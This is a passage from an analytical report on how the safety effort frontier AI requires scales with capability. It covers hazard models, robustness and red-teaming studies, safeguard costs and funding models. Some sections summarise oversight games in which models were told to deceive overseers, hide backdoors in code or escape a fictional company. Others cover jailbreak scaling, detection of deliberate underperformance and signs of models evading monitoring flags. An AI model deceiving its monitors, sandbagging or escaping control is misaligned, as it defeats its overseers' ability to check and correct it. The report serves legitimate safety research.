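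To keep this hazard constant, x has to shrink in proportion to C^(−ε/β). Suppose ε equals β and people consume 90% of output today. They can consume 45% after C doubles and 22.5% after it doubles again, so safety spending per dollar of consumption rises from 11 cents to $1.22 and then $3.44. Under the older formula it would stay at 11 cents, because a larger economy that spends the same share on safety buys more safety output. In the newer version, only the share spent on safety affects the hazard for a given C, so safety spending has to grow faster than consumption whenever ε is above zero.

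Growiec and Prettner then ask what happens if AI systems take over running the economy and the side effects of growth build up. If the AI's goals were fixed before anyone recognised the danger, it does nothing about it. Extinction then becomes certain in the long run, even if the hazard rises slowly. They test two slow forms. In one, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. In the other, it rises towards an upper bound.

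Neither form includes safety work. The table shows how much safety output would keep the hazard constant if, as in the older growth model, safety output divides the hazard and β is 1. Amounts are relative to the safety output needed when consumption is 100 times subsistence. The bounded column uses Growiec and Prettner's value for how quickly the hazard approaches its maximum.

| Consumption (multiples of subsistence) | Power law, ε = 1 | Logarithmic | Bounded |
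|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 201 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 3 | 203 |

Over the first tenfold rise, the bounded form is almost indistinguishable from a proportional requirement, so we could not tell the two apart using data from a poorer economy. Over the last tenfold rise, the bounded form is almost flat.

The paper's main calculations concern the accepted level of risk, which sets the height of the requirement curve but not its slope. Growiec and Prettner consider a planner choosing between growth of 1.75% a year without AI takeover and 30% with it, who discounts the future at 3% a year. If the benefit of extra consumption levels off at high incomes, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If the benefit keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner accepts up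 to 45%. With β equal to 1, moving from the tolerant planner to the cautious one multiplies the required safety output by about 215 at every level of capability, so two people who agree on every fact about AI could differ by that much about how much safety work is needed.

### Gan's model of the last stretch

The model Gan used to compare rules about compute shares covers a much shorter period. Its capability index runs from 0, when AI automates software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top experts.

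The laboratory's compute doubles every six months and is split among safety research, capability research and customers. In a companion paper, Gan asks whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety. The pace of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, so quadrupling that compute doubles the pace. Better models also speed up capability research, making it ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start for the same compute.

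Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. At the usual 5% share of compute, S grows by 0.086 a month. Half of that growth needs no dedicated compute because it comes from studying deployed models. The other half scales with the square root of safety's share of compute. Putting all compute into safety raises the share twentyfold but makes S grow only 2.7 times as fast.

Capability and knowledge together set the hazard:

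hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

State hazard builds up each month a model stays in use, while step hazard builds up with each gain in capability from training a stronger model, however long the gain takes. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged, except that researchers have more time to learn. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which uses the same hazard model, slower development raises the risk if state hazard is constant and there is no step hazard.

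Gan's S measures protection on a logarithmic scale, not researcher-years or compute, so it differs from the safety effort S of the earlier formulas. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to it halves the hazard, and adding 2.3 cuts the hazard to a tenth. Percentage changes in S therefore mean little. Doubling it from 1 to 2 cuts the hazard by 63%, and doubling it from 4 to 8 cuts the hazard by 98%.

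### The knowledge needed to meet a ceiling

Suppose a regulator sets a ceiling on the hazard. Setting the formula equal to the ceiling and solving for S gives

knowledge needed = ln(hazard without knowledge / ceiling)

Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within one month. This hazard is about 57 times the combined ceiling, so the laboratory needs enough safety knowledge to halve it 5.8 times, a drop of ln 57, or 4.05, in log hazard.

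This figure counts only state hazard. At full speed, step hazard is as large as state hazard, so a laboratory that reaches the last milestone at that pace needs one more halving, or 4.74 in total. Gan's formulas also give the requirement at earlier points:

| Capability index | Month reached at full speed | Hazard without knowledge (per month) | Knowledge needed | Knowledge a full-speed laboratory has |
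|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 0.39 | 2.07 | 1.30 |
| 0.75 | 17.0 | 1.6 | 3.47 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 5.6 | 4.74 | 1.55 |

The laboratory has a comfortable margin in month 11 and more knowledge than it needs until the end of month 13. After that its hazard exceeds the ceiling, and by the last milestone it is 24 times too high. In the last seven months the required knowledge rises by 4.4, while the laboratory's knowledge rises by 0.6.

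A deadline makes the requirement harder to meet. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so Gan lets each milestone arrive at most 12 months late, which leaves 30 months. Even if all compute goes to safety, reaching 4.05 takes 17.2 months at the assumed productivity of safety research. If productivity is less than 0.57 times the assumed value, it takes more than 30 months, and no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

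Gan also finds a plan that keeps both if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. The laboratory puts all its compute into safety for a year and then follows the original development schedule. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the original pace takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can stay in safety. At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other plan would work.

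A ceiling on monthly hazard limits total risk only loosely. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% if it developed at full speed. A ceiling can raise total risk if a company complies mainly by slowing down. In one of Gan's simulations, safety research is half as productive as assumed and developing at full speed still carries a 75% risk. The ceiling delays development by 25 months and raises the risk to 82%, because the company spends much longer with dangerous models.

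### From knowledge to effort

The amount of work needed to achieve the required 5.8 halvings depends on how work turns into knowledge, which the growth model and Gan's model represent differently.

If the unprotected hazard grows as C^ε and each researcher-year adds the same amount to S, the required effort grows only with the logarithm of C, so the requirement exponent falls towards zero. In the growth model, the hazard instead falls as a power of safety output, so S is β times the logarithm of safety output. Each halving of the hazard then requires multiplying safety output by the same factor. If β is 1, a 57-fold cut takes 57 times the safety output. If each doubling of safety research cut the hazard by only 5%, as Hazem's estimate assumes for the risk, the same 57-fold cut would take 79 doublings.

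The same hazard and the same ceiling can therefore imply an almost flat requirement or an impossible one, depending on how halvings are converted into research effort. Anyone who applies a halvings figure from Gan's model to a research budget has to choose one of these conversions.

In Gan's main scenario, learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount, so no fixed total of effort meets the requirement. At a given share, a laboratory can learn more only by taking more months. This strong assumption makes time more valuable relative to money than most funders would expect.

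### The value of one more unit of knowledge

Let H be the cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added up over the whole period. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H), so a 75% risk corresponds to an H of 1.39. A small amount of extra knowledge, ΔS, that arrives before the danger starts lowers H by H × ΔS. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by e^(−H) times as much, which gives

marginal value of knowledge = H e^(−H)

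Cutting every month's hazard by 1% reduces the risk of catastrophe most when H, the total hazard over all months, is 1 and the risk is about 63%. When the risk is lower, there is less to remove, and when it is higher, a small cut still leaves catastrophe likely. The table shows the gain from this cut.

| Risk of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard, H | Fall in risk from a 1% cut (percentage points) |
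|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.05 |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 99% should value the same 1% cut about equally.

The marginal value of effort is H e^(−H) times the knowledge that one more unit of effort adds. If the hazard falls as a power β of safety effort, that unit adds β divided by the effort so far, so the marginal value is β H e^(−H) / effort. The logistic function gave k p(1 − p) / S, which has the same structure but peaks when the chance of success is 50% rather than 37%.

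The value of new knowledge also depends on when it arrives, because it protects only against future hazard. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, so knowledge that arrives in month 15 is still worth three quarters as much as knowledge available at the start.

Putting an average risk into the formula can give a misleading result. Suppose a funder thinks H is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5. The risk is then 10% in the first case and 99% in the second, or 54% on average. If H were known and the risk were 54%, a 1% cut in H would lower the risk by 0.36 percentage points. But the cut lowers it by only 0.09 points if H is 0.1 and 0.03 if H is 5, an average of 0.06, or about a sixth as much. People who disagree strongly about AI risk often have something like this split in mind, so a value calculated from their average forecast is probably too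 high.

### Knowledge that fades

Gan's main scenario assumes that everything researchers learn from early models protects equally well against later ones. In a variant, this knowledge becomes less useful as capability rises, so that half of what the laboratory knew at the start still applies at the end.

A transfer share of 0.5 is a severe problem if it applies to knowledge, S, but a mild one if it applies to safety effort. A laboratory with 4.74 units of knowledge has cut its hazard 115-fold, and losing half of that knowledge would reduce the cut to 11-fold. If the hazard were inversely proportional to effort, losing half the effort would leave a 57-fold cut.

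Fading knowledge most affects the plan of learning for a year before developing, because what is learned early in that plan must last the longest. If half of knowledge fades, the plan needs safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as Gan assumes, up from 0.69. Gan's lower limit for any plan in this variant is 0.49, so a large range of cases remains undecided.

Fading knowledge on its own changes the best time for a pause only slightly. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability compute to safety. If all knowledge lasts, pausing at the start is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half fades, the best start is month 2, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only 0.03 percentage points compared with pausing at once, and the risk is about 31% either way. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research also becomes three times as productive by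 the end of the period. The best start is then month 9, which brings the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

Even that late pause might fail to meet Gan's ceiling, since no 12-month pause meets it under those conditions. With a ceiling about three times looser, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 do. Earlier pauses leave too little protection for the final models, and later ones start after the laboratory has breached the ceiling.

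### The judgements behind the 57

The scenario's numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Besides the 18 months and the 75% risk at full speed, its worked example gives a 40% risk if the government caps risk and outside assessors check it. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the 40% by assuming that such a regime works like a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant. The resulting estimate, that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, therefore also rests on judgement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lists further inputs as assumptions, including the equal split between state and step hazard and the concentration of danger in the second half of the index.

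The figure of 57 also partly reflects the assumed productivity. Gan sets the hazard that a full-speed laboratory faces so that it adds up to a 75% risk, then works backwards to what the hazard would be without any safety knowledge. For the final model, working backwards multiplies the hazard by 4.7. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the same procedure gives a final state hazard 254 times the ceiling, or 8 halvings.

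Other forecasters put the risk far lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Gan reran the scenario at 25%, 10% and 5% and found the same productivity limits, 0.57 and 0.69. The limits stayed the same because each run lowered the ceiling in proportion to the cumulative hazard. If the regulator kept the original ceiling and the risk at full speed were 25%, the final model would need only about a 12-fold cut, or 3.6 halvings.

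Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top of the index, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues, the laboratory has to keep the hazard low for much longer, so a requirement stated for the last milestone would be too low.

Gan's papers are single-author working papers from November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and takes responsibility for the results. The ceiling formula follows from the hazard equation in one line of algebra, so readers can check it. The weakest part is the 8.3% figure, which nobody has measured.

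## Measured costs of safety as models scale

No experiment supports Gan's figure for what a month of safety research achieves, but researchers have measured narrower things, such as how much computing power it takes to make a model resist attacks and how often a weaker model catches a stronger one deceiving it.

To find the requirement exponent b, an experimenter would hold the failure rate constant, vary capability and record how much safety effort each model needed. Few experiments do this. Most compare the failure rates of finished models, whose developers seldom publish how much effort they put into safety. If the failure rate falls as models improve, safety effort has grown faster than the requirement, but the requirement could still be rising steeply.

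### Adversarial training and model size

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, come closest to the right design. They used two families of open language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They trained most of the models to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. They then ran automated attacks and counted how often a model misclassified text it had previously classified correctly.

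Without safety training, larger models were not reliably safer. When the models judged film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Larger models are also not reliably better at resisting pressure from ordinary users. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested whether models keep to the evidence when a user pushes for a different answer. Pressure made little difference to some small models, but several mid-sized ones did much worse under it, and some larger ones did better again. In one condition, Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters got every answer wrong. Vulnerability to pressure seems to peak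 at intermediate sizes rather than rise steadily with size, though the comparison covers only two families of open models.

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, add the attacked examples to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. On several of Howe and colleagues' tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same attack success rate, but more computing power, because each round uses more of it. Required safety effort falls with model size when measured in training examples, but rises when measured in computing power.

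Attackers can also spend more. For the spam task, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against the compute the defender spends on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the slope, s, was below 1 at every model size, so doubling the training less than doubled the attacker's costs. Solving for the training gives

required training = (attack compute / c)^(1/s)

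where c measures how hard a model of that size is to attack. If s were 0.8, an attacker who doubled their compute would force the defender to do 2.4 times as much training. For any one model, then, the requirement grows faster than the attacker's compute.

But c rises with model size. Suppose c is proportional to size raised to the power g, and attackers' compute is proportional to size. Then b = (1 − g)/s, which is below 1 when g exceeds 1 − s. With s = 0.8 and g = 0.3, b is about 0.88.

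Howe and colleagues gave each model adversarial training worth 0.001% of the compute used in its original training, a constant tax. Attack success rose more slowly against larger models as the attacker's compute increased, measured as a share of the model's original training compute. This suggests that the required safety effort grows no faster than training compute (an exponent of 1 or less), though the experiment used classifiers far smaller than today's leading models. Larger models also kept most of their protection when an attack differed slightly from those in training, but models of every size were unreliable against a very different attack.

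The result may not carry over to misaligned goals. Every spam email has a correct label, and trainers can produce failures on demand and correct them. A system that hides a bad goal would not show trainers the failure they need to correct.

### Targets more capable than their attackers

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used open language models, whose safety training they had removed, to attack 29 target models ranging from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3. For each of more than 600 attacker-target pairs, they recorded the share of 50 harmful requests that the target eventually answered under the most successful of four attacks.

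They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and converted each score to odds, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1. Their median fit across targets is equivalent to

odds of attack success = 0.45 × (attacker's odds / target's odds)^1.73

This is a ratio-form contest function that uses exam odds instead of effort, multiplied by a constant that favours the target. When the attacker and target models are equally capable, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. The table applies the formula to a human attacker, who the researchers assume would score 89.8% on the exam.

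| Target's exam score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If attackers never improve, models become harder to break as they become more capable, even with no change in safety practice, so the required safety effort falls. But attackers can use AI too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best open models four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. If attackers stay that far behind and the ratio of odds holds steady, their success rate also holds steady, which favours a flat requirement.

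The fit leaves out safety effort because developers rarely disclose it. If newer models also had more safety training, some of the effect attributed to capability comes from that training. Four early Llama models, which resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, show how much safety training can matter. Panfilov and colleagues excluded them from the median fit. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

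Capability would also affect misalignment differently from refusals. A more capable model can refuse more accurately because it better understands what the user intends, but the same understanding would help a misaligned model work out what its overseers are looking for.

### Weaker overseers

Engels and colleagues designed four oversight games that are closer to misalignment, because the overseer's opponent is an AI trying to deceive it or escape. They rated each model's general ability with the Elo system used in chess, based on how often people preferred its answers. A model rated 400 points below its opponent would win about 9% of ordinary contests.

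| Game | Overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap | Side that gains more skill from capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargame | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% | Overseer |

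These rates already include any gain from using intermediate models as a chain of overseers. The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

If each point of general ability adds m points of skill to the overseer and n points to its opponent, the overseer must gain n/m points of general ability for every point the opponent gains to keep the same chance of success. This ratio was below 1 in the Mafia game and close to 0 in the debate and the wargame, because more capable opponents hardly did better in those two. It was well above 1 in the backdoor game, where the opponent's skill rose steeply with capability and the overseer's barely rose. If, as Canale argues, the steepest requirement eventually dominates, the backdoor game could matter more than the other three.

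The backdoor requirement may also level off. More capable models wrote working changes more often, but those changes were no better hidden. Once nearly every attempt works, extra capability might give the opponent little further advantage.

All the deception came from models that the researchers had told to deceive. In the wargames, strong and weak models tried similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones did not escape more often. A system with its own reasons to escape might search harder for a strategy, and opponents' performance would then rise more steeply with capability than it did in the games. Role-play may also exaggerate the danger, because a model that describes a clever escape may be unable to carry it out.

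### The running cost of safeguards

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on the overhead of a deployed safeguard. Its constitutional classifiers are models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

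In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare three newer designs with the previous generation. They paid people to try to extract detailed answers to dangerous questions, and counted an attack as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Compute cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
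|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one second | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Version built for full deployment | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Putting a low-compute classifier first, together with newer models and more efficient software, cut the classifiers' compute to about 28% of the previous generation's. The newest version uses about an eighth of that reduced amount. It replaces the first classifier with a probe, a small calculation on activity that the protected model has already produced. The probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. If the previous generation added about 24% to the model's compute, as the early version did, the newest adds less than 1%.

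The evidence for the fall in cost is stronger than the evidence for the gain in strength. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The payments and the questions also changed between tests. The newest version is probably no weaker than the old one, and it costs about a thirtieth as much.

The probe is a rare case where the exponent can be calculated by arithmetic. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe's compute grows in proportion to the model's width, the number of values that each layer passes on, while the model's own compute grows with roughly the square of its width. Doubling the width therefore roughly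 quadruples the model's compute but only doubles the probe's, so the probe's compute grows as roughly the 0.5 power of the model's.

The second classifier uses more compute than the probe, and the amount grows with the number of conversations it reads. If it stays the same size while the protected model grows, its share of compute falls. But the UK AI Security Institute warns that a stronger model may be able to hold a conversation that a weaker monitor can't understand. Developers would then have to enlarge the classifier along with the model, and its compute would grow more nearly in proportion to the model's.

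These figures cover about a year, a few Claude models and one narrow group of topics, and they leave out the research that made the classifiers cheap to run. With that research included, the evidence fits a large one-off effort followed by low upkeep costs.

Monitoring for misalignment takes much more compute than this. At OpenAI, it uses about 20% as much as the work being monitored. With Astra, OpenAI extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A misalignment monitor has to determine whether any action, in any kind of task, goes beyond what the user wanted, whereas a classifier for weapons questions can work from a written list of forbidden subjects.

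### The time it takes to defeat a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having its experts attack them. Its best-known comparison covers two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a reliable way to make the first model answer biological misuse requests, and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

This shows that effort works, but it is weak evidence about the slope because the developers' spending on the two safeguards is unknown. If one had spent 40 times as much as the other, the attacker's effort would only have grown in proportion to the defender's. Seven hours is also a small obstacle for a well-funded group, and the Institute's experts eventually got through the safeguards of every system they tested.

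Protection also varies greatly within a single generation of models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies 2025), a talk by an Institute researcher, reports that breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can remove the safety training from a downloaded model, and the developer can't repair it afterwards. For those models, more safety effort of this kind might add almost no protection.

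The Institute also compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with how well they resisted human attackers in a public competition. GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The Institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

This seems to contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who found that capability explained 83% of the variation once they set aside the four early Llama models. However, their attackers were all AI models that scored below the leading targets, while the Institute's figure comes from human attackers. They also included very weak targets, so their study probably covered a wider range of capability. Among models of broadly similar ability, differences between developers' safety work can easily hide any effect of capability. The Institute's result is probably more relevant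 to a funder interested in leading models, and it gives no reason to expect the required safety effort to fall by itself as models improve.

### Tests that may only track capability

These findings depend on tests that measure safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated with general capability and training compute. On such a benchmark, a model can look safer just because it is better at answering questions. An analyst would then conclude that the required safety effort was flat or falling, even though the improvement did not come from safety work.

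Newer evidence suggests a weaker link between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) measured the rank correlation between capability and scores on tests for misaligned behaviour. Its magnitude fell from 0.45 among 21 models to 0.16 when the sample grew to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.08. After adjustment for capability, a model's developer accounted for 34 to 57% of the variation in safety rank, depending on the test. This is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's view that developers' choices matter more than capability.

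One of the jailbreak tests was also too easy to show any slope. 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the scores don't show whether the best of them needed twice as much effort as the others or a tenth as much.

A safety benchmark can correlate weakly with capability and still be a poor measure of safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same thing mostly ranked models in a similar order, while those for safety often ranked them differently. The paper doesn't attribute this to poor design, since a safety concept may have several separate parts. If it does, each part could have its own exponent, and a slope measured on one benchmark may not apply to another.

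Some safeguards also become less effective as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar problem when it tested ways to detect deliberate underperformance, using models that had been told to underperform. On small models, detectors that read internal activity worked well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read only output got worse as tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complex task, both were less accurate. The monitors may have been confusing deliberate failures with genuine mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

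Weaker monitoring makes good alignment results harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Either better alignment or better concealment could explain the drop. OpenAI's other tests also point to better alignment, and its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Even so, if later models got better at avoiding flags, an exponent estimated from flag counts would be too low.

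## What published cost-effectiveness estimates assume

Published estimates of the value of safety work rely mostly on their authors' judgement of how hard the problem is, not on measurements like these. Four give enough detail to show what they assume about the requirement. All four treat catastrophe as a single event, and in three it happens when developers create superintelligence or AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks). Each model therefore uses only one point on the requirement curve, the safety effort needed when that event happens.

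This is a reasonable simplification if AI always becomes dangerous at the same level of capability. The slope of the curve then doesn't matter, because a longer wait gives researchers more time to meet the same requirement. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly lists the field's ability to grow its resources before the critical period as an advantage of long timelines. It concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if that period is 2 to 10 years away.

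The slope of required safety effort against capability matters if AI that arrives later is also more capable, for example because computing power could build up during the delay, or if the danger continues after it arrives. Several of the models also include the requirement in another number, such as a starting risk, so a reader can't tell whether it rises with capability.

### A number of years

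McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asks whether humanity would be safer if superintelligence arrived later. The answer depends on how fast alignment research lowers the risk:

risk if superintelligence arrives after t years = 50% − 1% × t

The 50% is a guess at the risk if someone had built superintelligence in 2022. McAleese chose a value between 90% or higher, the risk in a world with no alignment work, and philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for this century, which allows for a lot of future work. In the model, each year of research removes about one percentage point of risk, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve, and the model uses this time as its measure of difficulty.

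By this rule, delay lowers total risk as long as other dangers add less than about one point a year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters add about 0.0001 points a year, so they are no reason to hurry. Engineered pandemics and other risks from new technology matter more.

McAleese expects easy results to run out, the number of researchers to grow, and research to become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, and guesses that together these effects make progress roughly linear. McAleese argues that even uneven progress is still linear on average. But an average over 50 years is a poor guide to how much the next year of research would reduce the risk. If the risk instead fell by a constant percentage each year, from 50% to 0.1% over the same 50 years, the first year of research would reduce it by 5.8 percentage points and the fortieth by 0.05.

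The amount of work the field does in a year also changes. If the field grows 21% a year, as estimated in the first section, it does as much work in about 12 years as it would in 50 years at its starting pace. A steady fall in risk of one point a year then has at least two explanations. The requirement may be fixed, with returns diminishing so steeply that each doubling of total effort lowers risk by only 3.6 points. Or the requirement may be rising. Under the logistic success function with k = 1, raising the chance of success from 50% to 51% takes a 4% rise in the effort ratio. If total effort grows 21% in that year, the requirement must have grown about 16%. The two explanations give very different forecasts if the field stops growing.

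### An amount of money

Michael Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, represents difficulty as the total research spending that would make AGI safe. Nobody knows the amount, so Dickens gives it a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If donors have spent S by the time AGI arrives, then

chance of safety = Φ(ln(S/m) / σ)

Here m is the median amount required, σ is the uncertainty about it, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The result is very close to the logistic success function. The date of AGI has its own log-normal distribution, and unspent money earns a return. Donors want AGI to be safe and also value whatever money is left afterwards, with diminishing returns.

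The best spending rate depends on the median date of AGI. If the median is about 2050, donors should invest everything at first, then spend about 3% of their capital a year once that date is within a few decades. If it is a decade away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. These rates are low partly because leftover money is assumed to have value. Donors spent much more each decade, and sometimes everything they had, in an earlier draft that gave leftover money no value.

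The required amount, m, is the same whether AGI arrives in 10 years or 200. At a 5% return, an untouched fund grows 4.3-fold in 30 years and can then cover 4.3 times as much of m. If m also grew 5% a year, the fund would cover the same share whenever AGI arrived, and a later arrival would no longer be safer.

A commenter asked how the model would apply to people instead of money, and Dickens gave an example in which the field has 1% of the labour it needs, recruitment increases its capacity by 20% a year, and the median date is 2050. In this example, the model's best plan is to recruit and do no direct research until 2050. At 20% a year, the field would go from 1% to all of the labour it needs in about 25 years. If the requirement grew 30% a year, the field would have 0.14% of the labour it needs after 25 years of recruiting.

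### The chance of success today

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model of the same choice. A single funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers. Both have diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research spending makes the stock of research grow only 23% faster. The two stocks combine into a score called preparedness, S, and the chance that AGI goes well is

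p = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S0)))

This is the difference form from the theory of contests, with a constant in place of the attacker's effort. S0 is the preparedness that gives even odds of success, and l sets how steeply the chance rises around it. Users enter l and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, rather than S0 itself. These two inputs imply how much more preparedness is needed for even odds. The table shows this for the three main settings, with preparedness in the model's own units.

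| Setting | Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | l | Extra preparedness for even odds | Best yearly spending to 2030, median AGI date 2030 | Same, median date 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 | about 25% of capital | about 18% |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 | about 30% | about 12% |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 | about 35% | under 10% |

The hard setting requires about twelve times as much extra preparedness as the easy one, which is hard to tell from the 4% and 25% figures alone. If AGI is close, it is better to spend faster when the problem is harder. If AGI is further away, it is better to spend more slowly when the problem is harder, partly because the funder may be on the flat part of the S-shaped curve, where extra preparedness barely changes the odds.

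Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose their values and spent "at least five minutes" on each, in some cases only five. A later run that treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain found that the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6%.

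The success function does not change with capability, because S0 and l are the same no matter when AGI arrives. Two other parts of the model have some of the same effect as a rising requirement. Influence gets more expensive as more groups compete for it, until a unit costs 50 times as much as in 2015, and research loses 3% of its value each year as it becomes outdated.

Assuming that research loses 3% of its value each year is weaker than assuming that the requirement grows 3% a year. Under the first assumption, a unit of research from 2022 counts for 0.43 units in 2050, and a unit from 2049 counts for 0.97. If the requirement grows instead, both units cover only 0.43 times as much of the 2050 requirement as they would have covered of the 2022 one. Cook and Corlouer list as a limitation that their model treats research and capability as independent. They doubt that this matters much, since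 AI progress could make research easier as well as make it outdated.

### How much risk a year of GDP removes

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones takes the point of view of a whole country. He starts from the $10 million that US government agencies typically assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

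Whether a country should pay that much depends on what the money achieves. If it spends a share x of GDP every year until the danger arrives, the risk is

risk = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 e^(−Ax)

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, 1% in the main case, and φ is the fraction of that risk that money can remove, set at one half. A measures how effective the spending is. It is calculated from ξ, the share of the removable risk that a full year of GDP would eliminate, so a lower ξ means the removable risk is harder to reduce. Jones sets ξ at one half and the period at ten years, which makes A 6.93.

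The best share of GDP is the one where the last dollar buys as much in safety as it would in consumption. With Jones's other assumptions, this happens when

e^(Ax) = A × φδ0 × 122 × (1 − x)²

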